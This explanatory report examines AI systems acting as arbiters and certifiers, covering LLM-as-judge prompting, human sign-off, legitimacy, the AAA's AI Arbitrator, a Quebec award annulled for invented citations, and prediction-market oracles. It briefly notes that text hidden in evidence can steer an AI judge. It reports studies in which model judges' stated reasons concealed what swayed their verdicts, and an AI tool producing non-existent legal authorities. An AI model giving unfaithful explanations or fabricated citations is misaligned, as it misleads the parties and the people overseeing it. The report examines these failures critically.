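# AI systems as arbiters and certifiers of public claims: legitimacy, audit, appeal and failure

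## How an AI system judges a claim, and what makes a judgement legitimate

Arbiters and certifiers rule on other people's claims. An arbiter settles a dispute with a decision that takes effect, such as an order for a builder to repay a client. A certifier declares that a claim, product or project meets a stated standard, so that others may rely on it. Courts, auditors and inspectors have long done this work. Companies, online platforms and public agencies now give parts of it to AI judges, which are AI systems, usually language models, that take a rule and evidence and return a verdict. AI judges are in use or on offer in commercial arbitration, prediction markets, fact-checking, scientific review, carbon credits, security certification and state agency decisions.

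### The six parts of a judgement

Every judgement in these fields has a rule, evidence, a judge, a verdict, an effect and some form of review, even if the review is only a complaint that nobody answers. For example, a property website might let landlords put a "near a station" badge on a listing. The rule allows the badge if the shortest public walking route from the front door to a station entrance is 800 metres or less. The evidence is the address, a digital map and anything the landlord submits. The judge, a clerk or a program, applies the rule to the evidence. The verdict is yes or no, and the effect is whether the badge appears. For review, the landlord can appeal to someone who can change the result.

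Suppose a flat stands across a river from the station. The map shows a route of 1,100 metres over the road bridge, so the judge refuses the badge. But a footbridge that opened last month shortens the route to 700 metres. This is a wrongful rejection, a verdict that a claim fails a standard it actually meets. The judge read the map and applied the rule correctly, but its evidence was out of date. The landlord, who walks over the footbridge every day, is the person most likely to point this out.

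The opposite error, false certification, is harder to catch. It occurs when the judge decides that a claim meets the standard and it does not. For example, a judge that measures distance in a straight line may grant the badge to a flat whose occupants walk more than a kilometre. The landlord benefits and has no reason to complain, while the tenant who paid extra rent because of the badge took no part in the judgement. If the tenant demands money back, whoever settles the dispute acts as an arbiter, and the badge becomes evidence in this second judgement.

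### How a language model acts as judge

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. To make it a judge, an operator writes a prompt containing the rule, the evidence and instructions on the form of the answer. Ordinary software then extracts the verdict from the model's reply. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints a typical prompt for comparing two answers to a question. The prompt contains instructions to act as an impartial judge and not to favour an answer for its position or length, a list of the qualities that count, and a letter code for the verdict. Nothing in the set-up enforces the instruction to be impartial. Because the model receives the evidence in the same form as the rule, a sentence hidden in the evidence can also work as an instruction.

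*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three formats an operator can choose from: the model scores one item on its own, picks the better of two, or scores an item against a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the model's own knowledge may be unreliable. The model can apply the criteria one at a time or all together. It may also write its reasons before the verdict, after it, or not at all, according to a survey of common practice in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). The order matters because each word the model writes depends on the words before it, so the written reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first.

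Even when a model gives its reasons before its verdict, those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of texts with invented labels, for instance that one text dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the swap moved its choices by 71 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates. Two other models often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers, and their choices also shifted. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) found that five small open models that compared summaries heavily rewrote their explanations under misleading labels, even when their verdicts stayed the same. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and neither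 dealt with legal or commercial claims. Still, they show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how a verdict came about. A reader can check whether the stated reasons support the verdict, but finding out what influenced the judge requires changing one fact at a time and running the case again.

A similar doubt applies to human judges. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the legal scholar Eric Posner described a gap between how courts publicly justify decisions and how judges reach them. Language models learn from the public justifications, so they may reproduce judges' rhetoric but not the way judges decide cases.

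### Three degrees of delegation

An organisation can give an AI system more or less of the judge's role. In the smallest role, the AI advises the website's clerk, who may ask it to measure the route but decides on the badge. Under human sign-off, the AI drafts the verdict and a person approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. In the largest role, the AI decides, the badge appears or disappears at once, and people step in only to hear challenges. Sir Geoffrey Vos, speaking as Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, distinguished similarly between "machine-assisted" and "machine-made" decisions, and Legal Futures' *Vos* reports that he called for an urgent debate on where to draw the line.

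The largest difference on this scale is between the last step and the one before it. Researchers on oversight distinguish a human "in the loop", without whom the process yields no output, from a human "on the loop", who can correct the process from outside. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which takes the distinction from Baum and Laux, the two differ in kind. Verdicts stop if the clerk who signs the drafts falls ill, but they continue, with their errors uncorrected, without the clerk who hears the challenges.

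Human sign-off becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of cases grows. A clerk who must sign 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every case as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping under load. It describes outside monitoring as dependent on vigilance, which also declines. It recommends matching the form of control to the stakes. This requires escalation, which means passing a case from the AI judge to a human decision-maker under a rule fixed in advance. The website could send every route between 700 and 900 metres to a clerk and let the program handle the rest. Escalation cannot replace review, however, because the program would still handle a flat that the map wrongly places at 1,100 metres because it omits a footbridge.

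The phrase "human in the loop" reassures people more than it should. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites the scholar Ben Green's objection that human oversight policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. The public seems to share this assumption. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than human ones. The gap closed when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal, though it closed only partly for Black liberal participants. An operator can therefore gain most of the apparent fairness of human judgement by adding a minimal human review.

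### Four grounds of legitimacy

Legitimacy has two senses, which such experiments separate. In the sociological sense, which *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adopts, power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when that belief has good grounds. Four grounds recur, and each can exist without the others: the consent of the parties, legal authority, fair procedure and proven accuracy.

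Consent is the simplest source of legitimacy. If two firms agree to let an AI judge settle their disputes, the loser has a reason to accept the result, even if the method is no better than a coin toss. The agreement gives outsiders no such reason, so consent is a poor basis for certification. A landlord may accept a website's terms for awarding a badge, for example, but the badge is meant to influence tenants, who had no say in those terms.

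Legal authority is the power to decide, conferred by a statute, a court or another recognised public body. It can be enough to make a decision seem more legitimate. Abiri cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legality alone, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate to respondents in China. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

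Fair procedure gives those affected a known rule, a chance to present evidence, reasons they can understand and an impartial review. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that offering a hearing before an AI judge and making its decisions more interpretable both narrowed the perceived fairness gap with human judges. But fair procedure does not give an institution the authority to decide. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, issues reasoned opinions. Abiri objects that such a body can justify how the company moderates speech, but not why the company should hold that power.

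Proven accuracy means that someone has compared the judge's verdicts with reference verdicts (known facts, experts' rulings or earlier decisions) and published how often they agree. False approvals and false rejections need to be counted separately. If 900 of 1,000 listings meet the 800-metre rule, a program that approves every listing is 90 per cent accurate but grants 100 false badges. Accuracy also does not give a judge the right to decide. A hobbyist's program could measure every route in the city to the metre and still have no power to take down a badge.

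Abiri's central claim is that accuracy alone never makes power legitimate, because people also ask who authorised the rule and whether they can challenge the result. This is most convincing when applying the rule requires weighing values. A distance in metres has an agreed reference verdict, so a landlord who sees the measurement has little left to dispute. But for a rule such as "the tenant must keep the flat in reasonable condition", competent people disagree about the right answer. Nobody can prove accuracy in the same way, so legitimacy has to depend more on the other three grounds.

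### Auditability, contestability and the accountability gap

Two properties let outsiders find out whether those grounds are real. Auditability means that an outsider can reconstruct and test how verdicts were reached. For the badge, this would require the wording of the rule, the map as it stood on the day, the model version, the full prompt and the reply. Contestability means that a person affected by a verdict can challenge it before someone able to change it. A website that publishes all its records but doesn't respond to challenges is auditable but not contestable. If a website instead reverses any refusal when a landlord phones but keeps no records, its verdicts are contestable, but nobody can learn from it how often the program errs.

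A person's ability to contest a refusal depends on what they are told about it, and a true reason may not be enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example based on the rules for public housing in the United States. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone bars admission. A language model explains the refusal by citing only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it is refused because of the home. Across 20 models, the share of explanations that named enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision ranged from 23 to 99 per cent, with the most capable models at the top. AI checkers asked whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly all of these explanations. A strong checker found the faulty ones when asked whether acting on the explanation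 would work.

An accountability gap exists when a verdict causes harm and no person or body can be made to answer for it. In the badge case, the website might blame the model's developer, the developer might point to its terms of use, and the map company might blame the council for not reporting the footbridge, and each excuse may be true. Abiri uses "governance by no one" to describe the general condition in which a system offers no reasons, no identifiable author and no real review. An audit can trace the error to the map without settling who owes the landlord anything. Someone has to accept responsibility for such harm beforehand, or the law has to impose it.

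### The case for AI judges and the case against

Cost and speed are the plainest arguments for AI arbitration. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, claim that their AI arbitrator cuts the price of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. These are the seller's figures, but a reduction is credible, and small claims often go undecided unless a decision is cheap. Vos thought people would probably accept machine-enabled resolution of small disputes on economic grounds.

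The argument from consistency rests on firmer evidence, because human judges are so inconsistent. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, not far from chance. Some of that disagreement may reflect details missing from the court data, but missing details would also lower the first figure, so much of the difference between the two rates probably comes from which magistrate decided the case.

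In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy for the defendant did not, whereas sympathy had swayed the human judges at the margins. The main dispute is whether this is a merit. Norton and Rapoport (2025), a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, highlight Posner and Saran's own conclusion that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

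Consistency also means less than its advocates sometimes imply. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that different models return different outcomes from the same prompt, so an operator who changes supplier can change how everyone's claims are judged at once. A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If its map is outdated and lacks a footbridge, the program refuses every flat on the far side of the river, whereas at least some clerks would have known about the bridge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) counters that, in government agencies, a few centralised systems are easier to test and correct than a large human staff. That is a strong argument, provided that the operator allows the tests.

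The operator of an AI judge may well have an interest in its verdicts, even though the AI has no career to protect and no friends among the parties. The property website, for example, earns more if landlords like its badges, and it chooses the model, writes the prompt and sets the threshold. The AI's own lack of a stake is therefore weak evidence of impartiality until someone has checked who pays for the system.

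Evidence on the accuracy of AI judgements is mixed and dates quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeal body. GPT-4.1 extracted formal facts such as dates and parties with over 97 per cent accuracy, but the models' legal reasoning scored below 40 per cent on average. These results are weak evidence about later models. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on older risk-scoring tools, reports evidence that algorithms can outperform judges by being more consistent, but also a comparison in which a tool's recommendations produced more misclassifications than judges' unaided decisions.

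The Texas data also had errors and gaps, which a better model would not fix. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues identified the decisions that no good simple model of that magistrate could predict, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of the caseload. They read the hearing records and forms for a sample of these decisions and traced every one to an error in the data, to charges in another county, or to details that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. An AI judge working from the same database would have ruled on those defendants without that information.

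## Arbitration: AI-drafted awards in the United States and an annulled award in Quebec

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. Two parties agree, often in a contract they signed long before they disagreed, to let a person they both accept settle their disputes. Courts enforce that person's decision, called an award, and the loser usually cannot appeal on the grounds that the arbitrator got the law or the facts wrong. This saves time but leaves many mistakes uncorrected, so the parties have good reason to care how the arbitrator reached the award. In the United States, a leading arbitration provider now offers awards that an AI system drafts and a human arbitrator signs. In Quebec, a court annulled an award in April 2026 after concluding that the arbitrator had handed part of his work to an AI tool.

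### How the AAA's AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit organisation that has administered arbitrations since 1926. On 3 November 2025, the AAA and its international division, the ICDR, announced that their AI Arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes that could be decided on documents without a hearing (AAA-ICDR, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitral institution had used AI to generate awards. Others had only issued guidelines.

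Both parties must agree to the process. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 18 February, the claimant files online and pays $2,500, and the respondent has 10 business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and the case moves to ordinary AAA arbitration where the parties' contract provides for it. The fee covers the AAA's administration and the human arbitrator. A respondent who brings a counterclaim pays another $2,500.

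Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 from a shop owner for extra work, and the owner says she never approved it. The roofer has 10 business days to submit a statement, exhibits and legal authorities, the owner has 10 to answer, and the roofer has 10 more to reply. The AI Arbitrator then summarises the claims and exhibits, and the parties check the summaries. If the AI describes an email from the owner as an approval when she had only asked for a price, she can correct it at this stage.

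The AI Arbitrator then selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. The human arbitrator must disclose any interest in the outcome and any past dealings with the parties. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another.

The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process after the appointment. The AI summarises the whole case and the parties comment on the summary. The human arbitrator reads the summary and comments, then confirms the structure of the legal analysis. According to the American Arbitration Association's guide to the tool, *AI Arbitrator*, the arbitrator can also edit the summaries of key issues and give feedback on the AI's analysis of each one. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the final version. The award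 is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the parties can ask only for corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

This is a form of human sign-off, but the arbitrator is involved earlier than a clerk who approves finished drafts. Because the arbitrator has to settle the issues before a draft exists, they must think about the case before seeing an answer, which should make uncritical approval less likely. That benefit depends largely on what the arbitrator reads. The rules require diligence and confine the arbitrator to the parties' submissions, but they don't expressly require the arbitrator to read those submissions in full. If the AI's summary omits one of the shop owner's emails and she doesn't notice, an arbitrator who works from the summary will miss it too.

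### Training data, savings and cases decided

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. Two lawyers writing for Law360 (2025) put the number of training cases at about 1,400. The AAA then refined the system with examples labelled by experts, and construction lawyers and arbitrators tested successive versions. The awards record how arbitrators justified their decisions, some of which may have been wrong. A system trained on them should learn to reason about delays and defects as the AAA's arbitrators do, but it may also repeat mistakes they share.

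The AAA claims that the AI Arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration, and describes these figures as early results. But Law360 reported nearly the same percentages in December 2025 as expected savings, and the tool had not produced a single award as of March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The percentages therefore began as estimates from testing. They may prove right, but no outsider can yet compare them with a body of finished cases.

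The estimates of speed are also hard to reconcile. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports an AAA projection of 30 to 45 days to a final award in a typical small case, against the usual 60 to 75. That would save about 40 to 50 per cent of the time, roughly double the AAA's other figure. The rules allow more time than this projection. The three rounds of submissions and the five days for the award add up to 35 business days, or seven weeks, so the parties would have to file early to get an award within 30 days. That total excludes the time for comments on the summary and the 10 days in which the respondent decides whether to take part.

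Quinn Emanuel partly attribute the lack of awards to the need for both sides to agree to the process, either in advance or after the dispute arises. Agreement is hard to get once a dispute has begun, because the roofer wants a quick, cheap award while the shop owner still has the $40,000 and may be content to wait. Requiring consent makes the process legitimate between the parties, but it also keeps the caseload small, at least until companies start writing the process into their contracts.

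The AAA's page about the tool lists prizes and press coverage, but not the number of cases decided or how often arbitrators change the AI's draft. The frequency of changes would be more useful to know than the number of cases, because the AAA says humans decide every case, and whether they do depends on what arbitrators do with the drafts.

At the launch, the AAA promised to extend the tool to other industries, other types of case and larger claims. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), published in May, reported that other kinds of dispute would follow later in the year, though the AAA had not named them. According to Dechert, the AAA considers the tool unsuitable for now in disputes with live witnesses or complex factual issues. This limit is sensible because an arbitrator can check the AI's work by reading the same documents, but an AI that has only a transcript has less to go on than someone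 who watched the witness answer.

In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) also announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to help one party assess a commercial or construction dispute. A company uploads its side and receives a non-binding simulated decision. It may learn that its claim is weak and settle, which would save everyone money. But Dechert advise parties to organise their submissions for "AI readability" and test them on the simulator. A party that can afford to do this repeatedly could learn which wording produces better results before its opponent has filed anything. The AAA could measure this effect by submitting the same facts in different wording and counting how often the result changes.

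### What the human arbitrator adds

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the AI's role differently in its public statements and its rules. Its *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* page states that the AI does not make case decisions on its own and that a human arbitrator always decides the outcome. Under the rules, both parties consent to let the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The first version of the rules, *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), listed only reviewing, validating and finalising in that clause. The AAA added "revising as needed" three months later, although another rule already allowed arbitrators to rewrite the draft.

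The two descriptions are compatible, since a preliminary decision has no effect until someone signs it, but neither specifies how much of the deciding the human does. An arbitrator may read every exhibit, reach a view and use the draft to save typing, or may skim the draft, find it plausible and sign. In both cases the arbitrator has complied with the formal steps, and the parties receive the same kind of document.

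The losing party would struggle to tell which kind of arbitrator it had. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the system as "not a black box", because the parties can check how it summarised their claims. But they never see its analysis of the key issues or the draft award. A party can request documents from the case file, but the AAA can withhold any it determines to be privileged or confidential. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify. If the shop owner suspects that her arbitrator changed nothing, the best evidence would be a comparison of the draft with the signed award, but she has no assured way to get the draft.

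This secrecy lets arbitrators think in private and change their minds, as they always have. A party who saw an early draft in its favour would complain about a final award against it. The AAA could protect individual deliberations and still publish statistics: how many drafts arbitrators approved unchanged, how many they edited, and how often they reversed the result. Without such figures, the parties cannot check the arbitrators' review and have to trust it.

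The Law360 article predicts that challenges to these awards will focus on disclosure, fair procedure and whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgement. It suggests that a clear record of human oversight would reassure courts. A Quebec court has already dealt with the question of independent judgement, in a case where the parties had agreed to a human arbitrator and the only sign of AI involvement was the text of the award.

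### The award in Quebec

Centre de Santé Osman provides residential services for adults under contract with a public health authority in Montreal, now part of the agency Santé Québec. It claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for nearly two years in which it said it had places available but received no payment. A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, an association of such providers, governed the dispute. The agreement gave providers 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement and let the two sides jointly choose an arbitrator from a list of ten.

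The health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ sent the notice in August 2024. The authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim as too late. He heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August. Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, and Justice Martin Sheehan did so on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026).

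Accounts of the case describe the award's false citations differently. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) refers to non-existent case law, while the law firm Gowling WLG describes the authorities as hallucinated and irrelevant. The judgment examines five references. The first, a 2016 article attributed to a named legal scholar, could not be found. The next three are court decisions that do not exist, and the reference numbers given for them lead to unrelated cases. The fifth is an arbitration award that SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed does not exist.

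Justice Sheehan also looked at a real decision whose number was similar to the fifth reference's. It concerned a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited his authority for a 30-day limit set by contract. This decision is probably why some accounts mention irrelevant authorities as well as invented ones. The five references were the only legal authorities in the award's own reasoning, since its other citations were in summaries of the parties' arguments.

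### The ground that failed

Quebec courts can annul an award only on a short list of grounds, and they may not re-examine the merits, even if the decision is surprising or legally fragile. Osman and ARIHQ therefore could not have the award annulled just by arguing that Jeanniot had misread the law. At first they also claimed that he had violated their right to be heard, but they dropped that argument at the hearing and relied on two others.

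The first was that the award violated public policy. Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to change the limitation period (the time allowed for bringing a lawsuit), which is three years for a breach of contract. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the 90-day limit did this. Justice Sheehan rejected the argument for two reasons. First, a legal error, even about a rule of public policy, is not a ground for annulment unless the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles. Second, the 90-day limit applied to the notice, which had to come before any claim. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already accepted a similar clause that gave a construction contractor 120 days to give notice of a claim.

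The invented citations look stranger because a real appeal decision supported much the same result. Jeanniot had treated the 90-day limit as a "forfeiture" clause that the parties were free to agree on, and cited the non-existent decisions for that view. But Justice Sheehan considered it settled that forfeiture, the complete loss of a right to sue, has to come from legislation. A careful search might have led the arbitrator to a sounder argument for the same conclusion, or changed his mind.

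### Why delegation broke the agreed procedure

The second argument, that the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure, succeeded. The health authority pointed out that the use of AI is not a listed ground for annulment. Justice Sheehan agreed, but he held that any significant departure from the agreed procedure that calls the integrity of the process into question can justify annulment. Arbitration Matters' case note *Québec* also stresses that the use of AI was not in itself the issue.

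The Quebec Superior Court based the ban on delegation on several older principles. Parties who choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and integrity may expect that person to decide. The arbitrator must keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion. Writing the reasons is also part of deciding, and an arbitrator who lets someone else write them loses a check on first impressions. The judgment quotes an earlier observation by the Court of Appeal that people who try to justify a first impression in writing often discover that it was wrong.

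The court also drew on the maxim that "he who decides must hear", which means that a party has a real hearing only if the person who hears it also decides the case. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) treats this maxim as the foundation of the ruling, but in the judgment it is a supporting point that follows the arguments about choice, reasons and secrecy. Jeanniot had heard the parties in person, but the court was troubled that something that had not heard them seemed to have produced the legal reasoning.

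The ban still lets arbitrators use researchers, clerks, translation and citation aids, and notes from the parties' lawyers, and the rules of natural justice do not stop decision-makers from consulting colleagues. But arbitrators must remain responsible for the reasons, and nobody else may take control of the writing. Justice Sheehan also quoted the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which forbid judges to delegate decisions to an assistant or a computer program, whatever its abilities.

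The health authority cited rulings in which the Federal Court had accepted immigration officers' use of Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays applicants' files. Justice Sheehan found those rulings irrelevant because the evidence in them had established that the officer made the decision. Canada's immigration department also maintained that Chinook did not use AI to make decisions. A workable test, then, is that a tool may organise what the decision-maker reads as long as the evidence supports the conclusion that a person made the decision.

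The evidence for delegation was indirect. The health authority objected that no expert had testified that AI was involved. Justice Sheehan replied that a civil claim requires proof only on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Since all the authorities behind the reasoning were non-existent or "hallucinated", he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

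Jeanniot almost certainly did not check the references, since anyone who had looked them up would have found that they led to other cases. It is less clear whether he also let a machine decide. He may have made up his mind after the hearing and then asked a language model to find support. The court did not need to rule this out, because it considered writing the reasons to be part of making the decision. That argument is strong for a contested point of law, where the reasons can change the result, but it would be weaker for an arbitrator who had written out a full analysis and used AI only to polish it.

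The judgment's general remarks about AI, on which the ruling does not depend, are less convincing. Justice Sheehan wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, and a paragraph later that AI works by statistics and reproduces what seems most probable. The second description fits language models much better. He also stated that information given to an AI tool enters its database and may resurface in answers to other users. Whether this happens depends on the provider's terms and settings. The risk is a reason to check them, but it does not prove that every use breaks the secrecy of deliberations.

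### The remedy and what remains open

The court annulled the award, ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and awarded costs. Osman did not win the 1.2 million dollars it had claimed. It will get a decision from someone who has considered its case, but the new arbitrator will face the same 90-day clause and the same notice, sent almost three years after the final refusal, and could dismiss the claim again, this time citing real authorities.

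Under Justice Sheehan's ruling, wrong references or an arbitrator's use of AI in drafting do not automatically invalidate an award. A court weighing the seriousness of the breach and its effect on the award might uphold the award if the AI played a minimal part or the point was minor. He also left open what happens when the reviewing court has wider powers. On an ordinary appeal, or when a court reviews whether a public body acted reasonably, the judges can examine the decision itself and might uphold it despite a flaw in the process.

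A court reviewing an arbitral award cannot correct legal errors, so it has to pay more attention to procedure, which is all it can protect, than a court that can correct them and may forgive the use of AI because the result is right. Parties who choose arbitration have given up the right to a correct decision in exchange for a decision by someone they trust, so secret delegation to AI deprives them of a large part of what they agreed to.

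### Would the Quebec reasoning allow an AAA award?

The ruling does not bind courts in the United States, and the EU has its own rules on AI in dispute resolution. But the ruling's reasoning applies readily to the AAA's process, because it starts from what the parties agreed. Users of the AI Arbitrator have agreed to an AI draft, so producing one follows the agreed procedure. The objection about secrecy is also much weaker when both parties know that AI will be used in the deliberations and the AAA controls access to the data.

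Disclosure differs just as sharply. In Quebec, the parties inferred the use of AI from the false citations. Parties to the AAA's process know about the AI from the start and can correct its account of their case before the award. Quinn Emanuel suggests that this may make the process more transparent than ordinary AAA arbitration. That is probably right, because in an ordinary case the shop owner would learn only from the award that the arbitrator had misread her email.

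However, the parties to an AAA case consent to an AI draft that a human arbitrator will review and revise where necessary. If the arbitrator signs the draft without reading it, the process has departed from that agreement, and a party could again make the Quebec argument about delegation. An arbitrator whom the AI selects and who works from AI summaries also has a weaker claim to have heard the case than one whom the parties chose and addressed in person. The parties' right to correct the summaries partly makes up for this, but only if they notice what is missing.

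If writing out reasons exposes bad first impressions, an arbitrator who edits a fluent AI draft gets less of that benefit, even when the parties have consented to the draft. The AAA's process partly makes up for this by requiring the arbitrator to work through the key issues before the draft appears. Nobody has published evidence from AAA cases on how well this works.

Accountability for errors also remains limited. Under the AAA's rules, neither the association nor the human arbitrator is liable for anything they do or fail to do in the arbitration. Arbitrators generally have this protection because losing parties would otherwise sue them. But in ordinary arbitration, the protected person wrote the decision and has a reputation to lose. If an AI draft contains an error and the arbitrator misses it, the party who lost money may have no claim against anyone, even though the arbitrator's name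 is on the award.

### What experiments can and cannot settle

Both cases raise the question of what an AI would decide if nobody corrected it. Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment partly answers it. GPT-4o gave more weight to precedent than to sympathy. It behaved more like law students who had taken the same test than like the federal judges, and Posner and Saran tried and failed to make it behave more like the judges by changing the prompt.

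The result suggests what an arbitrator should look for in a draft, although GPT-4o is now an old model and a war-crimes appeal is far from a dispute over a roof. Suppose the roofer's contract requires written approval for extra work, but during a storm the shop owner begged him by phone to keep going. A draft that follows the clause strictly would reject his claim. A human arbitrator might decide that she had waived the clause, or that it would be unfair to let her keep the work for free. The draft would contain no false citation or factual error, so an arbitrator who only checked it for mistakes would sign it.

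The number of drafts that arbitrators change would therefore be hard to interpret on its own. If they change very few, the drafts may be excellent or the arbitrators may not be reading them. If they change many, the drafts may be poor or the arbitrators may disagree with each other. If arbitrators disagree as often as the Texas bail magistrates did, one arbitrator would rewrite many drafts that another had written with care.

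A better test would plant known errors. The AAA could prepare 100 drafts from closed cases, put a serious mistake in 20 of them, such as an overlooked exhibit or a misquoted clause, and mix them into training exercises for its arbitrators. Sign-off would deserve considerable trust if the arbitrators caught 18 of the mistakes, but little if they caught 8. A second group could decide the same cases without drafts to show how many errors people make unaided. Someone choosing between the two processes would need that comparison.

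Market pressure alone is unlikely to produce such a test. Parties may be content with a signature, whether or not the signer caught any errors, if a minimal human review reassures them as easily as it did most participants in the fairness experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. The AAA gains commercially from the parties' confidence, and its arbitrators gain from a higher volume of cases, as the association notes in its FAQ.

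A detection rate can't be calculated from the Quebec award either, because nobody counts the awards in which an arbitrator found and removed an AI's false citations. The case is still discouraging, because an invented court decision is among the easiest errors to catch, since its reference number leads straight to a different case. Finding an exhibit that a summary left out takes hours of reading the file. Jeanniot had only five authorities to look up, while an experienced arbitrator under the AAA's scheme would have to compare the draft with a whole case record for a share of a $2,500 fee.

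## Prediction markets: language models that decide what happened

A prediction market needs a ruling that binds thousands of strangers, unlike an arbitrator's award, which binds two parties who both know the file. Users of the market trade contracts on future events, such as an election result. A typical "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If "Yes" on a footbridge opening by 30 June trades at 60 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 60 per cent. Anyone who thinks the opening is more likely than that has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

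Prices carry this information only if traders expect somebody to declare correctly whether the footbridge opened. Platforms call this declaration "resolution" and use "oracle" for whoever or whatever makes it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gives a further, technical reason why markets that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, need an oracle. Every computer has to get the same result when it checks the ledger, so a contract stored there can't look up the news.

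When a prediction market declares the wrong outcome, money goes from people who were right to people who were wrong. CryptoPotato's *Polymarket Lays Off Employees and Ends Contractor Deals* reports $194.1 billion of trading across the sector in the third quarter of 2026. Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, handled $141.9 billion of that. Its rival Polymarket handled $17.3 billion on its US exchange and $17.1 billion on its international platform.

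### How UMA settles a Polymarket contract

Polymarket's international platform relies on UMA, a separate blockchain protocol whose token holders vote on disputed outcomes. UMA treats a claim as true unless someone pays to challenge it.

Suppose the footbridge opens on 28 June. Under Polymarket's published rules, anyone can propose "Yes" by posting a bond, typically $750. Other people then have two hours to object. If nobody does, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward, usually $5 according to Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?*. Nobody can challenge the result after that. A proposer who gets the outcome wrong, or proposes it too early, loses the bond.

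To object, a challenger posts a bond of the same size. The first challenge cancels the proposal without a vote, and somebody makes a new proposal, which can also be challenged. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate in UMA's chat channels, and the vote then takes about 48 hours. Votes count in proportion to the tokens behind them. Voters submit their answers in secret and reveal them later, and UMA takes tokens from those who answered incorrectly.

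Because the vote defines the correct answer, this penalty encourages people to vote the way they expect the majority to vote. The truth is the safest guess when the answer is obvious, but on a hard question it may be safer to guess what the largest holders want.

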